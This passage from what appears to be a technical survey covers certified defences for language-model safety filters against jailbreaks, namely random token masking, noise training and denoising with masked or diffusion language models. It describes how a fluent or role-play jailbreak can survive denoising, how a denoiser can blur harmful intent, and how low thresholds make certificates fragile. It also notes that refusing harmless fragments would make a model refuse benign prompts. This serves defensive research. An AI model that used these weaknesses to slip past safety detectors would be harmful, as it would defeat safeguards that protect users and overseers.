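Language models learn from complete text and are unreliable when most of the words are missing. If the model refuses only half of the thinned copies of a harmful request, the certified radius is zero. Cheng and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama 3 on safety-related prompts with randomly hidden tokens, teaching it to give the right verdict from the remaining tokens. They varied the share of hidden tokens during training, and hid tokens from the model's attention instead of deleting them so that the others kept their original positions.

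Cohen and colleagues trained image classifiers on Gaussian noise for the same reason, and both procedures are targeted defences. But noise training can achieve less with text than with images. Neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, so the subject of a noisy photograph is still recognisable. In a short request, the harmful meaning may depend on three words, and training cannot teach a model to recover them reliably once all three are hidden.

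The annotations by Chen and colleagues make it possible to estimate how much this matters. Suppose the method hides each token with probability β, and that a request becomes harmless once K particular tokens are hidden. That happens in a share β^K of copies, and a model that judges only what it sees will not refuse those, so p is at most 1 − β^K. Certifying one edit requires p to be greater than 3/2 − β. Both can hold only if

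β − β^K > ½.

For K = 3, the left-hand side is at most 0.385 for any β. The maximum is 0.47 for K = 4 and 0.53 for K = 5. Since K averages about 3.1, a majority vote could not certify even one edit to a typical AdvBench request.

A model could get around this limit by refusing fragments that contain nothing harmful, but it would then refuse many harmless prompts too, because they produce the same fragments. Exam questions like those in MMLU are unlikely to reveal this problem. Harmless requests that differ from harmful ones by only a word or two would be a better test.

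### A language model as the denoiser

Off-the-shelf diffusion models serve as denoisers for images, and some language models are a close equivalent for text. Masked language models learn to fill in hidden words, and some diffusion language models learn to restore text in which many tokens are hidden or replaced at random. Their ordinary training therefore uses the same kind of noise as a token certificate.

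Researchers first tried this on text classifiers. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) has the language model fill in the hidden words before it classifies the text. A later version, *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024), removes the gaps when too many words are missing, which worked much better than filling them in. Its certificate covers word replacements in classification tasks, not jailbreaks. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes MaskPure, a method by Gietz and Kalita that uses a masked language model to refill random gaps and matches or beats comparable defences without adversarial training.

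Chen and colleagues applied the idea to jailbreaks. They hid or replaced 10% of a prompt's tokens at random, restored the text with a diffusion language model, and asked an ordinary language model whether the request was unsafe. Their certificate covers only this detector and not the answers of the model behind it. When tokens were hidden rather than replaced, the average certified radius on AdvBench ranged from 1.0 edits for a detector based on Vicuna to 2.0 for one based on GPT-4o. According to their annotations, the limit set by the prompts' meaning was 2.1 edits.

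These radii depend on replacing the majority vote with a very low threshold. The system treats a prompt as harmful if the detector flags more than about one noisy copy in 22,000. When 10% of tokens are hidden, four edited tokens are all hidden in one copy in 10,000, which can be enough to pass the threshold. Five edited tokens are all hidden in only one copy in 100,000, which is too few, so no detector could be certified beyond four edits. A better denoiser can help the detector recognise more copies, but it cannot raise this limit. Replacing tokens at random has no such strict limit, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens it gives almost the same certificates. At a threshold of 10% or 50%, the average radius fell to zero for both kinds of noise.

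Such a low threshold works only if the detector almost never flags noisy copies of harmless prompts. Chen and colleagues told the detector to treat unclear requests as safe and set the threshold using harmless prompts, but they did not measure the false-alarm rate on a separate set. The low threshold also requires a lot of computation. If an attack pushes the share of flagged copies down to the threshold, the system needs about 65,000 copies for a 95% chance of at least one flag. Chen and colleagues used a million copies per prompt to compute the certificates, and the full set of experiments took about two weeks on eight data-centre processors.

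A language model used as a denoiser restores the most plausible text, which helps against gibberish but not against a fluent jailbreak. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the denoiser scrambled a GCG string and left the harmful request readable. In another, it changed "hack into" to "log into", which would hide the attacker's intent from a detector. Pratap and colleagues tried self-denoising on their role-play prompts, hiding 30% of the tokens and taking a vote over seven restored copies. The jailbreaks' success rate fell from 56% to 28% on Granite 4.1 but rose from 24% to 36% on Phi-4, though the rise was not statistically significant. They explain that the visible 70% of a role-play prompt largely determines the rest, so the denoiser often rebuilds the jailbreak.
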